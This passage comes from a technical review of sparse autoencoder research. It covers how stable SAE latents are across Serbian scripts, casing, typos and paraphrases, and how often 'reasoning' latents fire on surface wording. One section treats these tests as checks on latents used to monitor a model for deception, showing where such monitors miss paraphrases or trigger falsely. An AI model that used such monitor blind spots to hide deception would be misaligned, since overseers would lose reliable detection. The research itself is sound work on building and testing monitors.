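The most direct test of invariance is to write one sentence in two forms and compare the latents active on each. Switching between Serbian's two alphabets is an easier test to start with than changing case, because it doesn't change what a sentence means.

### The Serbian experiment

The March 2026 study *One Language, Two Scripts* ran this test on 30 groups of sentences, each containing an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. The English versions had 7 to 13 words. Google Translate produced Serbian versions in Cyrillic, a program converted these to Latin letters, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the translations.

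The study used five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and public SAEs with 65,536 latents at three or four layers of each model. It took the activation at the last token of each sentence and counted a latent as active if its value was above 0.1. These are the average Jaccard similarities $J$ of the active sets over all models and layers:

| Pair of sentences | Mean Jaccard similarity |
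| --- | --- |
| Same sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Original and paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Original and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

On average, changing the alphabet altered the active set slightly less than rewording the sentence did.

### Correcting for unrelated sentences

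If the two sets are the same size, a Jaccard similarity of 0.58 means that they share about 73% of their latents. This proportion is the Dice coefficient, $2J/(1+J)$, which here is $1.16/1.58$. For unrelated sentences, with $J = 0.28$, it is still about 44%.

This 44% is far more than chance would produce. If an SAE activated 60 of its 65,536 latents at random on each sentence, two sentences would share about 0.05 latents on average. The overlap must come from latents that are active at the end of many different sentences, perhaps because they respond to Serbian text or to sentence endings. To see how much overlap comes from having the same content, we can rescale the score so that unrelated sentences get 0 and identical sets get 1:

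$$J_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{1 - J_{\text{random}}}.$$

The corrected average cross-script score is $(0.58 - 0.28)/(1 - 0.28) \approx 0.42$. The next table shows each model's scores after the same correction, calculated from the unrounded scores. The paraphrase columns show averages across the two scripts.

| Model | Same sentence, two scripts | Unrelated, two scripts | Corrected | Paraphrase, one script | Unrelated, one script | Corrected |
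| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

The corrected cross-script score is four times as high in the largest model as in the smallest, mainly because unrelated sentences share far fewer latents in the larger models. In the smallest model, the same sentence in two scripts scored 0.501, and two unrelated sentences in Latin letters scored 0.493, so sharing an alphabet produced about as much overlap as sharing all the content. The finding that script matters less than wording holds only for the three larger models. It fails for the smallest model, and at 1B the two effects are roughly tied.

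The correction also changes the result for pairs that differ in both script and wording. The corrected score for these pairs rises from 0.13 to 0.33 as model size increases, while the raw score stays between 0.46 and 0.49. The raw score looks flat largely because the overlap between unrelated sentences fell as the models grew. *One Language, Two Scripts* instead suggests that larger models match content across scripts better but are also more sensitive to word choice, and that the two effects cancel out.

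### How far the result extends

Thirty sentences is a small sample, however many models and layers they are tested on. Karne, who wrote the March study, published a follow-up in June 2026 with 300 professionally translated sentences. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected 29% of the Serbian ones. The main experiment covered all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, using SAEs with 16,384 latents.

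Cross-script similarity averaged 0.73 in this study, compared with 0.63 for English paraphrases, so script again mattered less than wording. Serbian sentences and their Russian translations, both in Cyrillic, scored 0.50. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, which differ in language, script and wording, scored 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated pairs, which gives a corrected score of 0.30.

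We can't correct the 0.73 in the same way, because its baseline pairs a Serbian sentence with an unrelated Russian one in the same script. That baseline shows how much overlap a shared alphabet produces. To make the correction, we would need a baseline that pairs unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts, as in the March study.

Karne also tested Llama 3.1 8B, where cross-script similarity averaged only 0.48. The Llama and Gemma SAEs differ in size and training, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Llama depends more on script than Gemma. Switching Gemma to SAEs with 262,000 latents lowered all the scores but barely changed their order. Jaccard scores are therefore most informative when compared within the same dictionary.

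The cutoff of 0.1 in the March study probably had little effect. At layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, the SAE in the June study had learned thresholds of 201 or more, so every active latent was far above 0.1. Small fluctuations around the thresholds could explain some of the differences between active sets, but only 11.6% of active latents were within 10% of their threshold, so most weren't close enough to be affected.

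#### Familiar and unfamiliar scripts

Serbian may be an unusually easy case because people regularly use both of its alphabets. Karne cites an estimate that about 70% of Serbian text online is in Latin letters and 30% in Cyrillic, so training data from the web probably includes plenty of both. It includes far less text with erratic capitals or unusual token boundaries.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about script in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026). They converted text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages to Latin letters and looked for neurons and SAE latents selective for each language in both versions. The sets for the original and converted text typically had a Jaccard similarity below 0.3.

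The results differ partly because the studies measured different units. Verma and colleagues selected units for distinguishing one language from others, and such units are especially likely to respond to script. The Serbian studies included every active latent. Karne also points out that models rarely see text converted to Latin letters in this way, so the conversion makes the text less natural as well as changing its script. Both results can be true if latents for content are often shared across scripts and latents for languages usually aren't.

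#### The last token

The result also depends on where the experiment reads the activations. *One Language, Two Scripts* does not say whether its sentences end in a full stop, but most of the English sentences Karne quotes from the later dataset do. A full stop is the same token in both scripts, so some overlap there is unsurprising. If the unrelated sentences also end in full stops, the baseline correction should remove most of this effect.

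The remaining overlap suggests that the model carries similar information to the end of the sentence in both scripts. It is weaker evidence that latents for particular words respond to both scripts, because a latent for "dog" could be active on the Latin word but not the Cyrillic one, even if the same latents are active at the full stop in both versions.

Other ways of summarizing a sentence also have problems. When Karne used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the sentence, the similarity scores were close to 1 for all kinds of pairs. Averaging over tokens gave results that varied erratically from layer to layer. Reading the activations at a chosen word would be a better test of that word's latents.

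Neither Serbian study intervened on the latents to see how the model's output changed. The overlap therefore shows that the same latents are active in both scripts, but not that they have the same effect. A researcher could test whether the effects match by copying a latent's value from the Latin run into the Cyrillic run and checking whether the model's next predictions change as expected.

### How a large overlap can hide a failing latent

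In the largest model in the March study, the same sentence in two scripts shared about 79% of its latents, assuming sets of equal size. That sounds high, but unrelated sentences shared 35%. Suppose this 35% consists of general-purpose latents that are active at the end of almost any Serbian sentence, and that all of them survive the change of script. The other 65% are more specific to the sentence. Of these, the share that survives is

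$$\frac{0.79 - 0.35}{1 - 0.35} \approx 0.67.$$

So even in the best case, changing the alphabet would replace about a third of the latents that distinguish one sentence from another. The same calculation for the average over all models gives about 47%.

An average also can't show which latents fail. The average overlap would be the same whether every latent missed 21% of Cyrillic sentences or 79% of the latents worked perfectly and the other 21% were never active on Cyrillic text. Someone relying on a single latent would need to know which is true. Karne found that individual latents for content missed 21 to 30% of the Serbian versions, depending on the layer, even though the full active sets overlapped heavily.

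### Typos and flipped capitals

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied misspellings and irregular capitals by corrupting a chosen percentage of the words in a text, with one change per word. Each change swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one nearby on the keyboard, or flipped the case of some or all of the letters.

Their first experiment used a small GPT-2 model that they had trained on clean children's stories, with each character as a separate token so that typos couldn't move the token boundaries. As they corrupted more of the words, the number of different latents active over the text rose almost steadily. At layer 6, it was nearly 30% higher with an error in every word than on the clean text.

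Suresh and colleagues interpret the additional latents as spurious concepts that the model infers from unfamiliar text. The SAE could also be responsible. They trained it on activations from the same clean stories, so it may lack suitable latents for the activations that typos produce and approximate them with several unrelated ones. Counting active latents isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

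The increase also doesn't show how many of the original latents remained active, so measuring invariance requires comparing the two sets of active latents directly. Suppose a clean text activates 100 latents and its corrupted version activates 130. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets is $100/130 \approx 0.77$ if all 100 are still active, and zero if none are.

In Llama 3.1 8B, typos again increased the number of active latents, this time in a public SAE at layer 19. They also reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. With typos in 5% of the words in the questions, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. Two older OpenAI models also became less accurate, with GPT-4o mini falling from 82.1% to 74.9% and GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. The drops were somewhat smaller on a version of the test designed to exclude questions from the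 training data.

Since typos can change a model's answers, a completely invariant dictionary could hide the cause of a mistake. But the experiments mixed case flips with misspellings, so they don't show how much the case flips alone worsened the answers.

Suresh and colleagues also tested matched pairs of clean passages and error-filled speech transcripts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its latents on the transcripts moved towards their average values on the clean passages. Its accuracy at answering questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. But accuracy on the clean passages rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the improvement may have been unrelated to transcription errors.

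### A test for casing and tokenization

No published study appears to have applied the Serbian design to casing and tokenization, with matched sentences, suitable controls and a comparison between latents and raw activations. The closest is by Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared 1,000 English prompts with edited versions, using 27 SAEs from eight models, and always measured the latents at the end of a phrase that the edit had left unchanged. These are four of their six kinds of edit:

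| Edit | Example | Mean Jaccard similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap a word for one of the same type | "Maya" becomes "Olivia" | 0.78 |
| Add punctuation | "two tickets, for the jazz concert" | 0.69 |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | A sentence about an office window comes first | 0.38 |
| Add a format label | "Prompt:" comes first | 0.38 |

Adding punctuation changed the active set more than swapping a word, even though the comma doesn't change the meaning and the new name changes who bought the tickets. So a score of 0.69 for a change in casing would be hard to interpret without a score for a comparable change in meaning. The low scores in the last two rows show that earlier text can strongly affect latents at an unchanged phrase, so a casing test needs to keep the surrounding text the same. None of the six kinds of edit changed casing or split the same text into different tokens.

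#### Matched versions

Because capitals often change the tokens too, the test needs words that are single tokens in both casings. In Gemma 2, "running" and "RUNNING" meet this condition, which makes it possible to vary casing and tokenization separately:

| Version | Text at the target word | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | She was running by the river. | Reference |
| Capitals | She was RUNNING by the river. | Casing |
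| Split | She was runn / ing by the river. | Tokenization |
| Capitals and split | She was RUNN / ING by the river. | Both together |
| New meaning | She was reading by the river. | Meaning, with the form unchanged |
| Unrelated | The committee is MEETING on Monday. | Baseline for capitals |

The slashes mark token boundaries and don't appear in the text. To make the split versions, a researcher has to check that the model's vocabulary contains the pieces, then give the model their token IDs directly. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes models as approximately symmetric under such changes, meaning that they can still interpret the text but their internal states and outputs differ somewhat. A good SAE for such a model therefore needn't score exactly 1.

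The test should use several hundred sentences and exclude words such as "polish", whose meaning can change when capitalized. It could also include whole sentences in capitals, title case or randomly flipped case, which the tool *perturber* (2026) can generate. These versions change the context as well as the target word, so they should be analyzed separately.

The researcher should measure the latents at the last token of the target word, the first point at which the model has processed the whole word, and again at the full stop. The first measurement tests latents for the word itself, and the second shows whether the effect of the word's written form lasts to the end of the sentence.

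#### Controls and layers

Each kind of change needs its own baseline of unrelated sentences. For capitals, the original is compared with unrelated sentences that also have a word in capitals. For splits, the unrelated sentences should contain a split word. Correcting for this baseline then removes the overlap that any pair with the same difference in form would have.

The sentence with a new meaning provides a second standard. If "running" shares more latents with "reading" than with "RUNNING", casing affects the active set more than the change of activity does. The test can be scored by the share of sentences whose all-caps version is closer to the original than the version with the new meaning is. This is more informative than an average Jaccard score, which has no natural threshold for passing.

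Ideally, the test would cover every layer. If that takes too much compute, it should include several layers from the early, middle and late parts of the model, because early layers are still combining the pieces of split words and differences in form can become more prominent later. It should also use dictionaries of several sizes and from several training runs, since many latents don't recur from one run to the next. Uncertainty should be calculated with the sentence as the unit of evidence, because results for one sentence at thirty layers aren't thirty independent observations.

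#### Comparing latents with activations

The same test on raw activations helps to separate the model's sensitivity to form from the SAE's. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) provides a method for tokenization. It took the 1,000 most common English words, sampled 50 tokenizations of each, and measured how far the activation at the last token moved from its usual position at every layer. After scaling the activations to length one, the distance $d$ between them is related to their cosine similarity by

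$$d^2 = 2(1 - \cos\theta),$$

so the two measures rank pairs in the same order.

A cosine of 0.8 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 don't mean the same thing, so comparing them directly would be misleading. The share of sentences in which "RUNNING" is closer than "reading" to "running" avoids this problem, because the researcher can calculate it from cosine similarity for the activations and from Jaccard similarity for the latents. There are four possible results:

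| Activations closer for the same meaning? | Latents closer for the same meaning? | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Meaning outweighs form in both |
| Yes | No | The SAE exaggerates the difference in form |
| No | No | The model itself separates the two forms strongly |
| No | Yes | The SAE's active set leaves out some of the difference in form |

When Verma and colleagues shuffled the words in a text, the sets of language-selective neurons stayed fairly stable in all languages, but the sets of SAE latents changed more for several languages written in Latin letters. They think the neurons encode language redundantly, which hides differences that appear in the latents. Alternatively, small changes in the activations may have pushed some latents across a cutoff or selection threshold.

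For casing, the researcher could compare the latents' values before the cutoff. If these are similar for "running" and "RUNNING" but the active sets differ, the cutoff is causing the difference. If the values also differ, the SAE's encoder is separating the two forms, perhaps because training has given each form its own latent. In the remaining cases, a much larger reconstruction error on "RUNNING" would suggest that the dictionary lacks suitable latents for the word in capitals, so the active set for "RUNNING" would be a poor guide to how the model represents the word.

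## Testing single latents: missed paraphrases and false triggers

A person who monitors a model for deception usually watches one latent or a few, so those latents have to be tested individually. The test needs texts for which we know in advance whether the latent should activate. Some should express the latent's concept in unusual words, and others should use the usual words without expressing the concept.

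### Two kinds of error

A latent misses when it is inactive on a text that expresses its concept. A false trigger occurs when a surface cue, such as a typical word, activates the latent although the concept is absent. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, illustrate both errors with backtracking, which means giving up one approach and trying another. Models that reason step by step often write "wait" when they backtrack, so it is easy to mistake a latent for the word for a latent for the act. The middle two passages below, which come from their paper, tell the latents apart:

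| Passage | Backtracking latent should be | "wait" latent should be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait, this road is closed, so let's take the other one. | active | active |
| The route is blocked; let's return and try another. | active | inactive |
| Please wait by the entrance. | inactive | active |
| The shop opens at nine. | inactive | inactive |

Such passages may be scarce in ordinary text. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 passages involve backtracking and 90 of those contain "wait", while 10 of the other 900 also contain it. A latent that responds only to "wait" then has a precision and a recall of 0.9 as a backtracking detector, but it misses all 10 passages that backtrack without "wait" and fires falsely on all 10 that contain "wait" without backtracking.

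*SynthSAEBench* can compute precision and recall directly for every latent because its artificial data is built from known features. For a real language model, someone has to find or write passages that show whether a latent misses paraphrases or triggers falsely.

### Misses on similar texts

One way to look for misses is to start from a latent's label and collect texts that fit it. But if the latent is inactive on those texts, the label may be at fault. A watermelon latent with the label "fruit" would appear to miss every apple. Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the label out:

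1. They search two million tokens of text for places where the latent is active and keep 15 short snippets, mostly from its strongest activations.
2. They drop the latent if it is active in fewer than 15 places, or if it is inactive on more than a tenth of its own snippets once these stand alone.
3. They show the snippets to GPT-4.1-mini, which writes ten new texts of the same kind.
4. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it is active.

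They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 latents sampled, 2,061 passed the filter, and most of these had high sensitivity. But some latents with good labels had low sensitivity. Among the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

The new texts might have been poor imitations. To check, human judges compared texts with a latent's real snippets, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the snippets, compared with 83% of 24 genuine ones. They rated all 16 texts written for a different latent as unrelated or weakly related. So most of the misses are real, although a few may be due to the position of the target word. Eight well-labelled latents had a sensitivity of zero,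 and for three of them the new texts often began with the target word, which left the latent no earlier context to respond to.

Of the 1,347 latents that passed the filter, 82 (about 6%) were poor. This share doesn't cover the latents the filter removed, which made up 79% of those in the largest dictionaries. Tian and colleagues note that the filter may favour simple latents.

The test also varies context more than wording. GPT-4.1-mini is instructed to preserve every trait that the snippets share. In the printed example, the snippets all contain the word "resource", and so do the new texts. If a latent is active on "dog" but not on "DOG", its fifteen snippets would all be lowercase, the ten new texts would be too, and the latent could score a perfect 1. The method therefore finds misses that occur even when the typical words are present, and a latent's true miss rate could be much higher.

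Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained after correcting for how often latents are active, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE in a second, smaller collection. Absorption is one likely cause, but sensitivity also fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to limit absorption.

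### Misses on paraphrases

A paraphrase is a harder test because it changes the words themselves. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, had GPT-4o rewrite short web texts with different words and sentence structure, and reviewed the results by hand for changes of meaning. They define the sensitivity of latent $i$ as

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; \Pr_{x' \sim \text{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x') = 1\big],$$

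where $A_i(x) = 1$ means that the latent is active on $x$. In words, they take the texts that activate a latent and ask how often it is still active on a paraphrase. For each text they averaged the activations of up to 64 tokens into a single vector and applied the SAE to that.

They trained TopK SAEs on the eighth layer of GPT-2 small, with three widths, three values of $k$ (the number of latents allowed to be active) and three training runs for each combination. Latents that were active at least half the time nearly always survived paraphrasing. Rare latents, active on 0.5 to 5% of inputs, often did not:

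| Setting | Values tested | Mean sensitivity of rare latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active latents allowed, $k$ | 32 / 64 / 128 | 0.645 / 0.591 / 0.497 |
| Dictionary width | 3,072 / 6,144 / 12,288 | 0.575 / 0.589 / 0.570 |

Raising $k$ lowered sensitivity by almost 15 points, while width made hardly any difference. But raising $k$ also improved reconstruction. In the widest dictionary, the error fell from 1.35 to 0.89, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction error alone would give the least stable rare latents.

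#### Distance from the cutoff

Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to latents that only just make the cut. The margin of a selected latent is the distance between its score $a_i$ (its value before the cutoff) and the highest score outside the top $k$:

$$m_i = a_i - a_{(k+1)}.$$

If a paraphrase changes a latent's margin $m_i$ by $\eta_i$, the latent drops out of the top $k$ when $m_i + \eta_i < 0$. In one example, a sentence about the band BIGBANG transcending language was paraphrased to say that the band surpassed language barriers. A latent that had ranked last of the 128 selected, with a margin of 0.022, dropped to 155th. Small gaps between the last latent selected and the first rejected become more common as $k$ grows. The gap was below 0.01 for 10% of texts when $k$ was 32, and for 54% when $k$ was 128.

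When the researchers sorted selected latents into eight groups by margin, 94.1% of those nearest the cutoff were no longer selected after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. The 94.1% figure probably overstates how often active latents are lost, because the groups seem to include inactive ones. A TopK SAE also sets negative scores to zero, so a latent can be selected and still be inactive. The groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the study's 295 text pairs, which suggests that they include every selected latent.

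In a check on a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, about 24% of the 9,174 cases in which a latent was active on the original text became inactive on the paraphrase. The rate was 61.8% for the latents nearest their thresholds and 1.5% for those farthest away. The borderline latents dropped out because they had so little room above the threshold. Their values fell by only 0.43 on average, compared with 0.97 for the latents farthest from their thresholds. This is fairly encouraging for monitoring, because the values before the cutoff may still contain a usable signal after the latent has gone to zero.

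#### A training loss that protects the ranking

Huang and colleagues used this diagnosis to design an extra training loss. For each pair of texts, it takes the latents that are active on the original and compares their scores on the paraphrase with those of the $R$ latents just below the cutoff, which are the ones most likely to displace them. Let $B(x')$ be a smooth average of those $R$ competing scores that gives more weight to the highest. The loss is

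$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{i \in S(x)} \max\big(0,\; \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big),$$

where $S(x)$ is the active set on the original text. A latent adds nothing to the loss if it beats its competitors by at least $\gamma$, which they set to 0.01. Otherwise, training pushes its score up or the competing scores down.

On the texts used to choose the settings, the new loss raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.585 to 0.707. Training whole active sets to agree raised it only to 0.655, while widening the gap at the cutoff for all inputs lowered it to 0.428 and quadrupled the reconstruction error. On 1,712 fresh text pairs, which give a fairer estimate, the new loss raised sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 points, with almost no change in reconstruction. A rare latent still missed nearly half of the paraphrases. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, where sensitivity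 was already 0.929, it rose by 1.7 points, and in Gemma 2 9B it fell by 0.8 points.

A latent can also become more sensitive by being active on more or less everything, so the researchers tested the same latents on paraphrases of unrelated texts:

| SAE | Active on the true paraphrase | Active on an unrelated paraphrase | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary TopK | 0.690 | 0.452 | 0.238 |
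| With ranking loss | 0.755 | 0.507 | 0.248 |

Activity on true paraphrases rose by 6.5 points and activity on unrelated texts by 5.5, so part of the repair replaces misses with false triggers. Some of the improvement is probably real, because the score still rises from 0.43 to 0.50 after the same correction for unrelated texts as in the Serbian experiment. Activity on unrelated texts is also oddly high for latents that are supposed to be rare. This may be because averaging each text into one vector gives the SAE more similar inputs than single tokens would.

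### Why one study blames width and the other $k$

Tian and colleagues found that wider dictionaries had lower sensitivity. They also found that, at a fixed width, SAEs with more active latents had higher sensitivity. Huang and colleagues found the reverse, that dictionaries with more active latents had lower sensitivity.

The two results probably differ because they tested different activations. Tian's snippets come mostly from places where a latent is most active, and texts modelled on them should activate it strongly too. Raising $k$ lowers the activation a latent needs to count as active, so these texts can pass more easily. Huang's group counted every text on which a rare latent was active, however weakly. Raising $k$ adds more weak activations, which a paraphrase removes most easily. The same change to an SAE could therefore raise one score and lower the other.

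Huang's definition of "rare" also covers different latents at different values of $k$. In a TopK SAE with 12,288 latents, the average latent is active on at most 0.26% of inputs when $k$ is 32 and 1.04% when $k$ is 128. The rare group starts at 0.5%, so the average latent is too rare for the group when $k$ is 32 but belongs to it when $k$ is 128. This change in membership could explain some of the fall from 0.645 to 0.497.

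Huang's main experiment covers a fourfold range of widths ending at 12,288 latents, while Tian's covers a sixteenfold range ending at a million. An effect that builds up slowly could be too small to see in the narrower range. Huang's own check on Gemma 2 9B hints at such an effect, since going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents with $k$ fixed at 64 lowered sensitivity from 0.672 to 0.647. Both effects may well be real. An experiment that varied width and $k$ together in one large model, using both kinds of text, would settle most of this.

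Cutting $k$ to make latents more stable risks mixing several features into one latent. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data and allowed fewer active latents than the data had active features. The SAEs learned mixed latents and reconstructed the data better than an SAE with the correct features did. A mixed latent might survive paraphrasing well, since any one of its concepts could keep it active, but it would be of little use as a detector.

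### Adding an adjective

A paraphrase changes many words at once. *Beyond a Bag of Features* makes a much smaller change and still finds large losses. A yellow shovel is a shovel, so the latents that "shovel" activates in "This is a shovel" ought to stay active in "This is a yellow shovel", with some latents for yellow added. The study built 200 sequences of this kind, with up to five adjectives before each noun. If $A_0$ is the set of latents active at the noun without adjectives and $A_j$ the set with $j$ of them, the share lost is

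$$R_j = \frac{|A_0 \setminus A_j|}{|A_0|}.$$

It was typically between 20% and 60% and grew as the descriptions got longer. The broad pattern held in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost latents had been detectable in an earlier layer. Roughly four in five of these had values near zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative, so they had faded without the adjective actively suppressing them. The model may already have used the information in earlier layers. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because Matryoshka SAEs showed similar losses. Interference between overlapping directions also seems too weak to explain an effect this large.

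According to the study, its results may not carry over to paraphrases. An adjective adds meaning and changes the words just before the noun, so some latents should switch off. For example, a latent that responds to a noun directly after "a" should be active on "a shovel" and inactive on "a yellow shovel".

### When a miss is correct

Some latents track wording, so they should become inactive when a paraphrase removes that wording. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that an automatic method had labelled as third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label failed to activate it, and its actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. Replacing "Hates" with "Loathes" in such a title should make the latent inactive, and a test should not count this as a miss.

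A paraphrase can also change the grammar of a sentence. Changing "they decided" to "their decision" replaces a verb with a noun, and a latent for verbs should respond to the difference. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) trained a probe on a subset of latents to identify a word's part of speech. The probe was 88% accurate, compared with 54% for a control probe with random labels.

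A dictionary's average sensitivity therefore mixes faults with correct behaviour, in unknown proportions. Huang and colleagues accept that some of their rare latents may encode wording, and they leave open whether the latents that dropped out stood for concepts. To avoid this problem, a tester can state what a latent is supposed to track before testing it, then choose texts that keep that property and change everything else. A test of a "backtracking" latent would use text that keeps the change of plan but omits the word "wait", while a test of a latent for the word itself would use "wait" in a different context, such as a scene in a hotel lobby.

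### False triggers: latents for reasoning

Abstract labels such as "reasoning" make the boldest claims, because people can reason in almost any words. Researchers often look for reasoning latents by comparing worked, step-by-step answers with other text and picking the latents whose activity differs most. But worked answers also have a distinctive vocabulary, full of "first", "so" and "let me". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three conditions for a genuine reasoning latent:

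1. It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
2. It isn't activated by other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning.
3. It stays active when a paraphrase changes the style and vocabulary but keeps the logic.

The usual comparison tests only the first.

#### Why sparsity might favour cues

Their theoretical argument concerns an activation with two parts. One is a stable cue, such as the direction for "wait", with strength $a$. The other varies from one piece of reasoning to the next and is spread evenly over $n$ directions, with a total strength of about $b$:

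$$h = a\,v + \frac{b}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \xi_j w_j.$$

Here $v$ and the $w_j$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and the $\xi_j$ are independent standard normal variables. The dictionary is ideal, with exactly one latent for each direction. The code that minimizes squared error plus an L1 penalty $\lambda$ then comes from shrinking each coordinate by $\lambda/2$, or setting it to zero if it was smaller than that.

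The cue survives with strength $a - \lambda/2$. The varied part suffers far more, since its strength is divided among so many small coordinates, most of which may fall below $\lambda/2$. Its expected squared length after coding is at most

$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{n}}{2b}.$$

With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $n = 400$, the cue keeps 0.9 of its strength. A typical coordinate of the varied part is about 0.05, half the size needed to remain nonzero, and at most 5.4% of the varied part's squared length remains. Raising $n$ to 1,600 lowers this bound to below 0.01%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. If the code keeps ten coordinates and the varied part has 1,000, the code captures at most 17% of that part.

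The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that the cue is the only thing all reasoning has in common. If a language model also had a stable direction for "this text is backtracking", that direction would be just as efficient to encode, for the same reason, and the SAE should keep it. So the theorem shows how a latent for "wait" could stand in for a latent for backtracking, but it doesn't rule out a backtracking latent. The paper presents the theory as motivation for its experiments.

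#### Inserting words into ordinary text

For each candidate, the researchers found the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly in reasoning text. They then inserted these into 64-token passages of ordinary text, usually three tokens at a time, and measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the change in the latent's average activity divided by its standard deviation. They tried eight ways of inserting the words and kept the strongest result for each latent.

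The main experiments took the top 100 candidates in each of 14 configurations, which combine three models, several layers and two collections of reasoning text:

| Strongest effect of inserted words | Share of candidates, lowest to highest configuration |
| --- | --- |
| Large ($d$ of at least 0.8) | 23–66% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 6–16% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 14–25% |
| Negligible or not significant | 10–55% |

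The paper's headline figure, that 45–90% of candidates respond to inserted words, combines large, medium and small effects. Adding eight configurations with other models and other ways of choosing candidates, for a total of 22, widens the range to 43–96%.

#### Counterexamples for the rest

Candidate latents that didn't respond to inserted words might still depend on a style or sentence pattern. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro the texts that most activated each of these latents and asked it to guess the pattern. Gemini then wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning but dropped the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a false trigger if it raised the latent's activation above half of its highest value on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below 5% of that value. Gemini had up to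 ten rounds to find three of each, and then gave a verdict.

This test covered 248 of the 364 remaining candidates in the main experiments and 126 in the additional configurations, and none passed. One latent in Gemma 3 4B was active on the model's solution to a problem about sharing 17 candies between two children. It was also active on instructions for assembling a bookshelf that began with "I first need to determine", but inactive on an impersonal version of the candy solution that still divided 17 by 2 and noted the remainder. The latent seems to track a first-person way of announcing steps.

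#### How much the result proves

The headline range includes small effects. If only large effects are counted, the range falls to 23–66%, and to 1–8% in two Gemma 2 models. A small effect means that a latent's average activity shifted slightly, not that the words alone can activate it.

Keeping the best of eight insertion methods also raises the figures. Luck is not the reason, because with 500 passages in each condition, chance alone would rarely produce a $d$ of 0.2 even in eight attempts. But the result shows only that some way of inserting the words affects the latent, not that the words affect it wherever they appear. This limitation matters less because, in the configuration the paper examines most closely, putting the words at the start was the best method for about 70% of latents. In the same configuration, inserted words raised average activity from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for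 real reasoning text. The median rose from 26 for ordinary text to 69 with inserted words, less than halfway to the 144 for reasoning text.

The search for counterexamples is so strict that few detectors of any abstract concept would pass it. Gemini could propose up to 50 texts of each kind, and three successes of each kind were enough to count against a latent. The search shows that exceptions exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are in the text a monitor would process.

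Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. Working out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom is arguably reasoning. One latent was active on a passage in which the model considered where AI research was heading before it answered. The paraphrase leaves out this deliberation and says only that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so it was reasonable for the latent to be inactive. The candy example has neither problem, because its paraphrase keeps all the arithmetic.

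The candidate latents were chosen by a comparison that favors distinctive wording, so it is unsurprising that so many of them track wording. In the same model and layer, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents for one collection of reasoning text were also in the top 100 for the other. Latents for reasoning in general should have appeared in both lists. The study is strong evidence against trusting reasoning latents found by this comparison, but much weaker evidence that SAEs contain no reasoning latents.

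### Concepts spread over several latents

Ma and colleagues tested latents one at a time and acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many of them. *The Culture Within* (2026) found this for a different behaviour, a model's decision to "resist" in tests of cultural reasoning. It scored predictions by AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Information used | Llama | Gemma |
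| --- | --- | --- |
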